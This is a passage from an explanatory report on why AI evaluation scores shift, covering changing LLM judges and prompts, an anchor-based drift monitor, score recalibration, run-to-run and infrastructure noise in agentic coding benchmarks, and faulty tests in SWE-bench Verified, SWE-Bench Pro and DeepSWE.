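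Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested instead whether a new judge makes more correct decisions, in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. In July 2026 they compared Qwen3 models of four sizes and four successive MiniMax releases on four datasets with human labels. Only two of the 18 comparisons between a model and the next larger or newer one showed a reliable gain in accuracy, and both were between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading answer pairs, accuracy rose from 46% with the smaller of these two models to 62% with the larger. No MiniMax release was reliably more accurate than the previous one, and on two of the datasets the largest Qwen3 model scored slightly lower than the smallest.

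The MiniMax releases may still not be interchangeable. Two judges can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different items, and the test Yang and colleagues used detects only a net difference. Also, in three of the four datasets, the judge chose the better of two answers. A judge that became harsher on both answers equally would still make the same choice, so these comparisons can't show a change in severity.

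When the judge changes, the ranking of the evaluated models often changes less than their scores. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), replacing GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge left 81% to 92% of individual verdicts unchanged and affected the models' scores more than their ranking. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that a judge whose scores differ from human ones by up to 5 points can still rank the better model higher. A gate that compares two versions can rely on this only if the same judge scores both.

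In all these experiments, the researchers chose the replacements, and nearly all of them were openly announced. A silent update under an unchanged model name may behave differently. The essay study checked for such updates by giving every judge the same 12 essays three times during data collection. The check showed that Sonnet 4 had become unavailable, but it found no change in scoring that would have stopped the study. It covered only a short period on one platform.

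### Small edits to the judge's prompt

Editing a judge model's instructions can change the grader even if the model stays the same. Yagubyan reworded the judge prompt without changing its meaning and tried both versions on ten questions. The majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases. On the essays, rewording the Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order from lenient to harsh, with a rank correlation of .89. In English, the correlation was only .56, so a judge that was relatively lenient under one wording could be relatively harsh under another.

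A grader's scores also depend on the format in which it must give them. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the numerical scale and found that the scores still differed after conversion to a common range. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the GPT judge's agreement with people was .82 on a 0–5 scale, .76 on a 0–10 scale and .81 on a 0–100 scale. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of open-weight judges to find out why a 1–5 rating and a true-or-false label can disagree. It found a shared internal signal of quality, which separate and fragile parts of the model convert into each format. The model's internal assessment may therefore be more reliable than the score it outputs.

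*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports the largest effect, but it also has the smallest sample. In its experiment, ChatGPT scored the same eight saved outputs with three versions of the judge. The average score was 0 out of 10 with the original version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. The original version found a disqualifying format error in all eight outputs, and the later versions found none. This is one experiment on eight outputs, so it shows only how far an edit can move a score.

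Many edits to a grader have little effect. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score 495 summaries with two slightly different prompts. The model matched the human score with both prompts or with neither for 439 summaries (89%). That count includes summaries it got wrong both times, and its two wrong scores may have differed.

### People whose criteria change as they grade

People can also change how they grade as they work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes this as "criteria drift" in a study of practitioners who graded model outputs in order to build automatic graders. People need criteria before they can grade, but they learn what they care about by grading, so they add or redefine criteria as they go. Some criteria depended on which outputs people happened to see.

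A panel's criteria can change as it marks, which can distort a comparison between two versions. If the panel marks all the current version's answers before the candidate's, it judges the candidate by criteria it developed along the way. Mixing the answers and hiding which version wrote them spreads the change over both versions, but this doesn't help if the current version's answers were marked last year.

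The study was small and qualitative, so it shows that criteria drift occurs but not how much it changes a score. Experiments that replace a judge model can't measure this, because they keep the written criteria fixed. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) write in *PromptOps* that most research on disagreement between people and judge models uses static data or looks at separate human interventions. A direct test would have people re-mark saved answers after grading many new ones, and compare their marks with those of people who had only waited before re-marking.

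Training and a settled rubric probably limit the problem. The two trained people who marked the English essays differed from each other by only about 1% of the scale on average, but this doesn't show whether either would give the same marks at another time. Agreement between people also varies widely by task. Yang and colleagues report chance-corrected agreement of .92 on one set of general answers and .56 on a set of technical questions. When agreement is that low, some of a judge model's apparent errors may be errors in the human marks.

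### A fixed grader that faces new answers

A grader can also become less accurate without changing. Kleinkop and colleagues use "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with the intended human standard when the cases it grades change. This differs from grader drift in the sense used so far, because the judge would still give the old answers the same marks.

In one experiment, a judge scored 500 turns of online-shopping conversations in sequence, with an abrupt change in the mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases after turn 214. The judge's prompt was revised at intervals using human scores for the conversations already seen. In one set of runs, where low-scoring cases came first, a method that rewrote the scoring rubric cut the GPT judge's error before the change by 54% compared with the original prompt. Immediately after the change, its error was 8% higher than the original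 prompt's, probably because the rubric had become too specialised for the earlier cases. By the end, after further revisions, it was 32% lower.

Judging by the paper's figures, the unchanged original prompt's average error fell from about 0.8 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale when the cases changed. New inputs can therefore make a fixed judge look better as well as worse. The researchers created the shift and gave the system immediate, reliable human scores, which a working program rarely has.

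New models are a common source of new inputs. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (ICLR 2026), Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each test paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one both when it was shown first and when it was shown second. On olympiad-style mathematics problems, every judge was less accurate on the newer models' answers, regardless of its base model or training method.

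Some of that loss may come from harder comparisons, since a strong model's wrong answer can look more convincing. But outdated training also contributed. Judges trained on the newer answers were up to 7.6 percentage points more accurate on them. They were also nearly as accurate on the older answers as the judges they would replace, and sometimes more accurate. This is reassuring about replacing judges that choose between a right and a wrong answer, but the experiment did not measure severity.

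The danger for a release gate is a judge that marks the current version accurately but makes more mistakes on a candidate that writes differently. An anchor set of old answers won't reveal this, because a fixed judge gives those answers the same marks every time. The team needs people to mark some of the candidate's answers.

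## Telling a changed grader from a changed model

When a product's average score falls, either the product has become worse or the grader has become harsher. A team that blames the wrong one either rolls back a good version or leaves users with a bad one.

A team can check whether the grader or the model has changed by having the current grader mark old answers again. Suppose a judge model gave last month's answers an average of 82 and gives this month's 78. If it now gives last month's saved answers 78 as well, the judge has become harsher. If it still gives them 82, this month's answers are worse or this month's requests were harder.

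Doing this once is simple, but a live product has to be checked continuously, and repeated checks cause more false alarms unless the test accounts for the repetition. *Who Drifted*, a preprint from June 2026, describes a monitor designed for continuous checking.

### How the anchor monitor works

As the product's answers arrive, a cheap judge model marks every one, and a stronger, more expensive judge model marks a sample (30% in the main set-up). A product monitor uses these marks to test whether quality has fallen on any criterion, such as helpfulness, in any topic. It treats the strong judge as correct, so if that judge becomes harsher, the monitor can raise a false alarm about the product. A second monitor therefore checks the strong judge against an anchor set.

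The anchor set has 200 answers with frozen human marks. The strong judge marks all of them before monitoring starts. After that, for every five answers in the stream, the current judge re-marks one randomly chosen anchor. With all marks on a scale from 0 to 1, the monitor calculates a gap:

g = (judge's mark − human mark + 1)/2

The gap is 0.5 when the two marks agree and lower when the judge is harsher. The baseline q is the average gap over the whole anchor set at the start. A judge that was slightly harsh from the start has a baseline below 0.5, and only a change from that baseline counts as drift.

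The monitor accumulates evidence in the form of a bet that the judge has become harsher. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies this after each anchor by

1 + λ(q − g)

The monitor sets the stake, λ, from earlier gaps before the new mark arrives, and caps it so that the wealth can't become negative. A separate bet with the sign reversed tests whether the judge has become more lenient.

The table follows the first bet over four anchors, with a baseline of 0.5 and, for simplicity, a fixed stake of 1.

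| Anchor | Human mark | Judge's mark now | Gap g | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.984 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.250 | 1.230 |

Four anchors provide little evidence. But if the judge now marked every anchor a quarter of the scale lower than people do, the wealth would grow by 12.5% with each anchor and exceed 100 after 40 anchors, or 200 answers in the stream. The real monitor can increase its stake as evidence builds up, and in tests with a shift of this size it raised an alarm after a median of 120 answers.

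The alarm threshold is 2R/α, where R is the number of criteria and α is the accepted probability of ever raising a false alarm. Each criterion has two bets, one for harshness and one for leniency. With five criteria and an α of 10%, the threshold is 100.

### Why the team can look at any time

If the judge hasn't changed, the average gap for a randomly chosen anchor equals the baseline. The expected multiplier is then 1 for any stake, so the bet is fair.

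Suppose many gamblers each start with 1, make fair bets and stop if they reach 100. If more than 1% of them got there, their average wealth would be above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The probability that one bet ever reaches 100 is therefore at most 1%, and the probability that at least one of ten bets does is at most 10%. This limit, called Ville's inequality, covers the whole stream of answers, so the team can check after every answer without raising the risk of a false alarm. Repeated checks using an ordinary test with a fixed 5% threshold would raise that risk.

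The guarantee is less exact for a live judge than in the paper's experiments. The experiments replayed stored marks, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same mark. A live judge's marks vary, so a baseline from one pass over 200 anchors is only an estimate. Over a long enough stream, even a small error in that estimate could set off a false alarm.

### From two alarms to a verdict

When the strong judge becomes harsher, both monitors may raise an alarm, and the product monitor may do so first. *Who Drifted* therefore adds a guard window of W answers, which the team waits out after a product alarm before blaming the product. The verdict is "none" if neither monitor has raised an alarm, "judge" if the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm or within W answers after it, and "system" if the product monitor has raised an alarm and the anchor monitor has not done so by the end of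 the window.

Suppose the product monitor raises an alarm at answer 600 and the anchor monitor at answer 780. With a window of 300 answers, the verdict is "judge". With a window of 50, it would have been "system" at answer 650, and the team might have rolled back a healthy product. But with a wide window, a product that really has declined stays in use longer.

### How well the monitor worked

*Who Drifted* tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 marked answers, with any change coming after answer 300. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. Detection took a median of 498 answers. But the new judge was more lenient, and the product monitor detects only declines, so this change was very unlikely to set off a false product alarm.

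Giving the same judge a stricter prompt was a harder test, because it lowered the scores that the product monitor used. The product also got worse in half of the 120 runs, but the preprint counts "judge" as the correct verdict in all 120. It also repeats the experiment on a set of summaries with the same settings. Costs in the table are relative to running the strong judge on every answer.

| Guard window | Correct verdicts, assistant answers | Cost | Correct verdicts, summaries | Cost |
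|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 answers | 91 of 120 | 64% | 115 of 120 | 63–65% |
| 150 answers | 102 of 120 | 66–67% | 119 of 120 | 63–68% |
| 300 answers | 110 of 120 | 68–71% | 120 of 120 | 63–73% |

The monitor did better on summaries because the stricter prompt lowered their marks by more. The change to Gemini 3.5 Flash was harder to detect on summaries. The monitor caught it in 50 of 60 runs and returned "none" in the other ten.

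The preprint compares the betting method with a rolling z-test, which checks the average of recent gaps against the baseline after every new mark and raises an alarm at the 5% level. The preprint calls the z-test standard industry practice but cites no survey. The z-test raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method. The Page–Hinkley test, an older method, raised false alarms on 8% of these streams after calibration but detected the more lenient judge in only 8% of runs.

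These results depend on having enough anchors. With only 50 anchors, and one re-marked for every 20 answers, the monitor detected the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4 of 60 runs. When the researcher made the judge harsher by a quarter of the scale, this smaller set-up wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the product monitor raised its alarm about 300 answers before the anchor monitor did. A team that makes its product monitor more sensitive therefore also needs to re-mark anchors more often or wait longer before deciding what changed.

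The method is also much better at detecting a changed judge than a worse product. When only the product declined, the main set-up returned "system" in 41 of 60 runs on assistant answers and missed the decline in 17. A verdict of "none" is therefore weak evidence that the product has not declined.

A call to the strong judge costs $0.00156, and a call to the cheap judge costs an eighth of that. Having the cheap judge mark every answer therefore costs 12.5% as much as having the strong judge mark them all. The strong judge's sample adds 30% and the anchors add 20%, which accounts for most of the 64% total. For 1,000 answers, the version with the widest window costs about $1.10 instead of $1.56, excluding the human marks for the anchors. A much cheaper set-up costs 21% of full strong judging but misses most declines in the product.

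### What the anchors can't detect

The product may have become worse even when the verdict is "judge". Of the 110 correct verdicts on assistant answers, 53 came from runs in which the product had also become worse. The rule returns "judge" in such cases by design, because the product alarm depends on marks the team can no longer trust. After a "judge" verdict, the team still has to check recent answers with a grader it trusts.

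Anchors also go out of date. If a company starts to prefer shorter answers, last year's human marks no longer represent what it wants, and people have to mark the anchors again. Because the monitor pools all topics, it may miss a judge that has become harsher only on code.

The most serious gap is one that any fixed judge has when it grades new kinds of answers. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, September 2026) measured how much this affects comparisons between agent versions. Judge models decided whether patches from 35 coding agents fixed 250 software problems, and test results served as the reference. Li compared 20 pairs of agent versions with each of three judges, for 60 comparisons in total. In 32 of them, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. In eight, a team relying only on the judge would have announced an upgrade that the tests couldn't establish. The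 judges also accepted more failed patches from more capable agents.

Finding such errors requires reference marks on new outputs. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a production system in which people mark about 300 recent outputs every week, with extra weight on newer catalogue items. The judge passes if its results stay within a band set by the average and spread of marks from at least three human raters. The band widens when the raters disagree more, so the judge isn't penalised for cases that people also find hard. The judge stayed within the band throughout a large online trial. This check can detect both a changed judge and an unchanged judge that handles new material badly, but it requires human marking every week.

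### Pinned versions and overlap scoring

Many teams can avoid part of the problem by pinning the judge, which means requesting a specific dated version of the model instead of a name that the provider can point to a newer one. They also need to keep the judge's prompt under version control. The judge then changes only when the team changes it, and the team can first run the old and new judges on the same answers.

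A release gate can get this overlap simply by having the new judge re-mark the current version's 500 saved answers and then mark the candidate's, so that the same judge has scored both. At the prices in *Who Drifted*, re-marking 500 short answers costs about 78 cents, though long agent transcripts would cost more.

Some judges have no dated version, and a provider's serving software can change even when the model doesn't, so a small scheduled check helps detect changes in the judge. The essay study, *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested a check that compares a judge's old and new marks on the same 20 essays. Marks were out of 1,000, and the change in marks had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points across essays, so the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of about 11 to 23 points. The check detected four of the five version shifts at least 86% of the time, with a false alarm rate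 of 4% to 6%. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, required about 100 essays.

Checking the average change worked better than checking agreement with human scores. A monitor based on agreement detected the 133-point shift from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 only 77% of the time with 20 essays. It also didn't show whether the judge had become harsher or more lenient, which the team needs to know to correct the scores. However, the 20-essay check doesn't correct for repeated testing, so a team that ran it every day at a 5% false alarm rate would expect a false alarm about every three weeks.

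When a team plans to replace its judge, it needs to check more than the average score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* proposes an audit of about 200 judge calls on anchors that include both sound and flawed work. The team shouldn't use the new judge if more than half of its scores are the same number or if it barely separates sound work from flawed work. The audit then tests whether the old and new judges rank the work more differently than two runs of the same judge would. If they do, the team has to re-score its saved outputs or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, the team can convert them.

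The researchers set the thresholds by convention, but formalised them only after they had data on the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral pairs, so the audit's results on those pairs can't validate them. A later test on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 supports the diagnosis, but the anchors understated the size of the change. The two judges' scores fell on different sides of the selection threshold for 12.5% of the anchor proposals, compared with 33% of the full pool. For Gemma, the anchors had overstated the change, showing a shift of 0.30 standard deviations when the pool showed 0.11.

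### Recalibrating the scores

Converting scores makes sense when a team has a long record from the old judge and can't re-score it all. The simplest method compares the scores from each version of the judge with human scores on a shared set of answers. If one version scores those answers 50 points below the human scores on average, the team adds 50 points to all of that version's scores.

In the essay study, separate corrections from 100 human-marked essays reduced the false 133-point decline that came with Sonnet 4.6 to an average of 0.1 points. A single school would still see some error, because the result varied with the choice of essays (standard deviation 6.6 points). The researcher tested these remedies after the registered part of the study, so they still need to be confirmed on other data.

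Correcting the average score reduces the error in individual essay scores much less than the error in the average. Across all the judges, the typical error per essay fell from 191 points to 160. With Nova Lite as the judge and a pass mark of 600, the correction cut the share of essays that wrongly failed from 56% to 10% but raised the share that wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter still got the wrong result. A team can therefore use corrected scores to follow a year group's average, but not to decide which students pass.

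The same problem appeared when *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* tried to convert old Gemma scores into new ones. Every conversion it tested was less accurate than using the old scores unchanged. The new Gemma scores weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, so adding the same amount to every old score can't reproduce the new ones. Conversion worked better for GPT-5.5, where it cut disagreement at the selection threshold from 33% to 19%.

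Correcting pass rates with a judge's error rates from one product version can also make a comparison with the next version less accurate. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the old version's correct patches and 30% of its failed ones. The usual correction for a measured pass rate a is (a − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30). Suppose also that both versions solve half of the tasks, and that the judge still accepts 90% of correct patches but accepts 42% of the new version's failed ones because they look more convincing. The judge then passes 60% of the old version's patches and 66% of the new version's, a false gain of 6 points. After the correction, the old version scores 50% and the new one 60%, so the false gain grows to 10 points.

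Li found this effect in real comparisons. Corrections based on the old version raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the calculation broke down in about a quarter of the resampled datasets. Marking outputs from both versions avoids the problem, but the judge then adds little. With 80 tasks marked for both versions, the judge's verdicts narrowed the uncertainty interval by only 5%.

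Some systems instead rewrite the judge's prompt when its marks move away from human ones. In an exploratory test, Kleinkop and colleagues rewrote the prompt whenever the judge's average error over the last 20 human-marked cases passed a limit. For one rewriting method, the judge's error over the whole stream of cases was 0.47 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.53 when rewrites followed a fixed schedule. But every rewrite creates a new grader, and the fixed schedule could produce seven versions of the prompt within 500 cases. Scores from different versions aren't comparable unless the team also re-marks some of the same answers with each one.

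### When a provider withdraws a judge

Pinning a version works only while the provider offers it. During the essay study, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it marked the English ones. The researcher noticed at the next scheduled check, when the requests for all 12 test essays were refused. The researcher kept the Portuguese scores and reported no English results for that judge, because the study's rules, fixed in advance, didn't allow a substitute. Li had a similar problem when Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 of 8,750 patches. Li used the other three judges for the main analysis and reported the incomplete results separately.

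When a provider replaces a judge model, a study can drop that judge, but a release gate has to keep running. If the provider gives notice, the team can have both judges mark the anchor set and the current version's answers while the old judge is still available. Without notice, the team can still compare the new judge's marks with the old judge's stored marks on the same answers. This works only if the program saved the answers and their individual marks, because an average doesn't show which answers the two judges mark differently. The team can also compare each judge's marks with human marks on the anchor set.

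A provider can't withdraw an open-weight judge from a team that keeps the model's files on its own machines. The team still has to re-mark the anchors after updating the software that runs the model, since that can also change the scores.

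## Failures that are not the model's: reruns, machine settings and faulty tests

An unchanged model can score lower than it did last week even if the grader hasn't changed either. The gate may record a failed task because the model took a different route through it, the machine ran out of memory, or a test rejected a correct answer.

### Ten runs of the same agent

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much coding agents' scores vary when nothing about the agents changes. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. A combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

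That range overstates the difference a team should expect between two runs, because the best and worst of ten are further apart than a typical pair. A better guide is the standard deviation between runs, which was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of an unchanged agent differ by about 1.7 points on average, and by more than 3 points about one time in six.

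Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the scores steadier. The software that serves a model splits its calculations across processors and handles several requests together, which causes small rounding differences that can change which word is most probable. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B in one scaffold still scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. For a fine-tuned version of the same model, temperature 0 also cut the average pass rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. A team that chose this setting to get steady scores would have tested a worse agent than the one its users get.

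A small difference early in an attempt can decide the outcome, because each word the model generates depends on all the earlier ones. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to fix the same problem in Django, a web framework. Its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then, in one run, it planned to "search for" a piece of code and looked in a single file. It put its fix in the wrong place and failed. In the other run, it planned to "check" the source code, looked through a whole directory, and passed.

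Many differences between runs on individual tasks cancel out in the total score. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports that its coding agent scored between 17.3% and 18.7% in six runs on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark of the same kind, but solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. A task that passed last week and fails today is therefore weak evidence of a regression, even when the total is fairly steady.

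Results also vary between runs on tasks other than coding. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes a task on which one model earned 68% of the points in one run and none in another, although the testers had reset the software to the same state before each run. They picked this task as an illustration, so it shows how far results can vary but not how often they vary that much.

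Repeating the whole evaluation and averaging the scores reduces this noise, but detecting small differences takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median variation, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% sensitivity takes nine runs of each version, and a 1-point difference takes 36. These numbers apply only to the same 500 tasks, so they don't include the data noise from the choice of tasks.

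### Memory limits on the test machines

An agent usually works in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and a share of a machine's memory and processors. Two settings control that share. The guaranteed allocation is the amount the machine reserves for the container. The kill limit is the amount at which the machine shuts the container down. If both are 2 gigabytes, a program that briefly needs 2.1 gigabytes ends the attempt, even if it would have finished correctly. With a kill limit of 6 gigabytes, the same program would keep running.

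Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company noticed this problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, didn't match the public leaderboard and machine errors ended as many as 6% of its tasks. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's machines guaranteed that amount and killed any container that exceeded it, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed it briefly.

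Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six resource configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no limit. It used the same Claude model, harness and tasks throughout.

| Limit on resources | Attempts ended by infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

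Tripling the memory limit prevented almost two-thirds of the errors but didn't clearly raise the score. Anthropic's explanation is that most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway, because the agent was trying things out and wasn't heading toward a correct solution when it ran out of memory.

The company says it saw this in its data but gives no counts, and the overall scores are not enough to confirm it. The error rate fell by 3.7 points between 1x and 3x. If half of the attempts that no longer hit errors had passed, the success rate would have risen by just under 2 points, which is about as much as the scores varied across that range. A gain of that size can't be distinguished from noise in an experiment this small.

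Beyond 3x, the extra resources prevented more crashes and also let agents use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running memory-intensive test suites. The error rate fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4, so the rescued attempts would account for less than half of the gain even if all of them had passed.

One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data analysis, which can use up a tight memory limit before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from agents that use little memory to agents that make good use of tools that need a lot of it. When the test decides whether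 a product can be released, the right limit is the one the product will run under.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, with up to five times the usual memory, and the score rose by 1.54 points. Other Claude models showed the same pattern on Terminal-Bench, though the size of the effect varied. Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other developers' models.

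*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing the limits on both memory and the agent's time raised scores on the second version of Terminal-Bench by about 5 to 10 points across several models. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks on which agents kept running out of time.

A time limit also makes the score depend on the speed of the equipment. If the model provider responds slowly or a request has to be repeated, the agent has less time left for the task. Tasks running at once on one machine share its network connection, which slows the downloads that nearly all of them need. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, though it hasn't measured this. A gate can limit this effect by running both versions at the same hours on the same machines, so that slowdowns affect both.

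Comparisons between organisations lack this protection, and Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match. Some testers publish their set-ups. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), lists 8 processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 100 minutes for each task. When CAIS tested GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's own scaffold, the model scored 54.7%, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. For the smallest version of the model, the gap was 0.3 points. Machine settings could explain the larger gap, but so could chance or a difference in software.

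### Interrupted runs and missing grades

Many attempts end before the agent has had a fair chance. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of Terminal-Bench results, excluded about 27% of all trials because of crashed containers, failed logins, provider interruptions and similar faults. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, lists 1,182 runs of eight agents. Errors or cancellations interrupted 345 of them (29%). Both shares are higher than Anthropic's 6%, which was evidently not an extreme case.

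Epoch AI showed how much evaluation results depend on the company that hosts the model. It ran several open models through different providers and, for this experiment, counted a task as failed if errors persisted after three retries. The problems included refused requests, cut-off answers, empty answers and limits on answer length that were lower than advertised. The providers had noticeably more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with the established Qwen3.

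That pattern is a problem for a release gate, because the newest version is likely to have the most spurious failures and may look worse than the one it is meant to replace. Epoch AI normally makes sure that no errors remain before it publishes a score, except in pathological cases.

The grader can fail as well. In tests where an agent talks to a simulated customer, the harness often starts the grader only when the conversation ends in an expected way, such as when the agent calls a closing tool. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) points out that a scaffold which ends conversations differently may never trigger the grader, and that programs usually store a missing grade as a failure. In the benchmark that *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examined, grader failures distorted each agent's score by 24 to 34 points and changed the ranking of the top agents.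 Smaller errors are harder to notice, since a 3-point error looks like an ordinary regression.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

A test can be faulty even when the machine running it is reliable. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects, and the tests come from the change that fixed each bug. The model receives the report but not the tests. Programmers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that works equally well.

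OpenAI tried to remove such tasks when it created the benchmark in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and 500 remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of the tasks most likely to be faulty. The company ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

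They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail of the solution that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, and models often fixed the described bug but failed on the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

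The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model had trouble with. OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16.4% of all 500 are faulty. The tests for the other 362 can be passed, since o3 consistently solved those tasks, but they may be too lenient. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

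In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for lenient tests. They wrote tests for code that the existing tests never ran, and generated plausible but wrong fixes to see which ones the existing tests accepted. This produced stricter tests for half of the 500 tasks. When they regraded the 30 best agents, about one in five of the patches (proposed code changes) that had passed now failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

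Some of the new tests may be too strict, which would make one in five an overestimate. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found lower rates. One found that, on average, 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong for three systems on SWE-bench Verified. Another checked 251 patches from an older agent by hand and found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed. The studies used different agents and different definitions of a correct patch, so the true rate is uncertain, but each found enough wrong passes to matter when scores differ by two or three points.

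### SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit, which OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for every task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed in two ways:

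- AI agents with access to each task's code ran its tests and investigated why models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion before they could see the filter's analysis. They classed 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, some prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce, and other prompts are misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description specifies one space where the hidden test requires two. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers found this last fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in only 4.1%.

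These percentages refer to the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% in the February audit, because the filter examined all 731 tasks. But nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks it didn't flag, so both counts omit any faults it missed. The two reviews also started from the same 286 flagged tasks, so they aren't independent estimates of the total.

A random sample avoids that dependence on a filter. Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, states on its site that its audit of SWE-Bench Pro's tests found 8% false positives (wrong solutions that passed) and 25% false negatives (correct solutions that failed). According to VentureBeat, which gives slightly different figures of 8.5% and 24%, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used a judge model to decide whether each patch solved the problem.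 The corresponding rates for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

These figures are consistent with OpenAI's audit finding that SWE-Bench Pro has a serious problem, but they are weak evidence of its exact size. The same tests grade every attempt at a task, so a few bad tasks among the 30 could account for much of the 24%. The judge model may also have made mistakes, and Datacurve has a commercial interest in the comparison.

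DeepSWE's low rates deserve similar caution. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks have handwritten tests that check what the software does, not how it is built. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran the tests on the benchmark's own reference solutions, and all 113 failed on the first try. A fault that affects every task is unlikely to be in the tasks, and Kim found that the test machine lacked a software component. After Kim installed it, four reference solutions still failed, even when retested one at a time. The cause could be bad tests, tests that fail at random, or software that had changed since the benchmark's release.

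Four out of 113 is 3.5%, which doesn't contradict Datacurve's 1.1%, because a random sample of 30 tasks would contain none of the four about 29% of the time. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), a June revision, removed tests that failed at random and repaired tasks affected by changes in other software.

### How faulty tests cap the score

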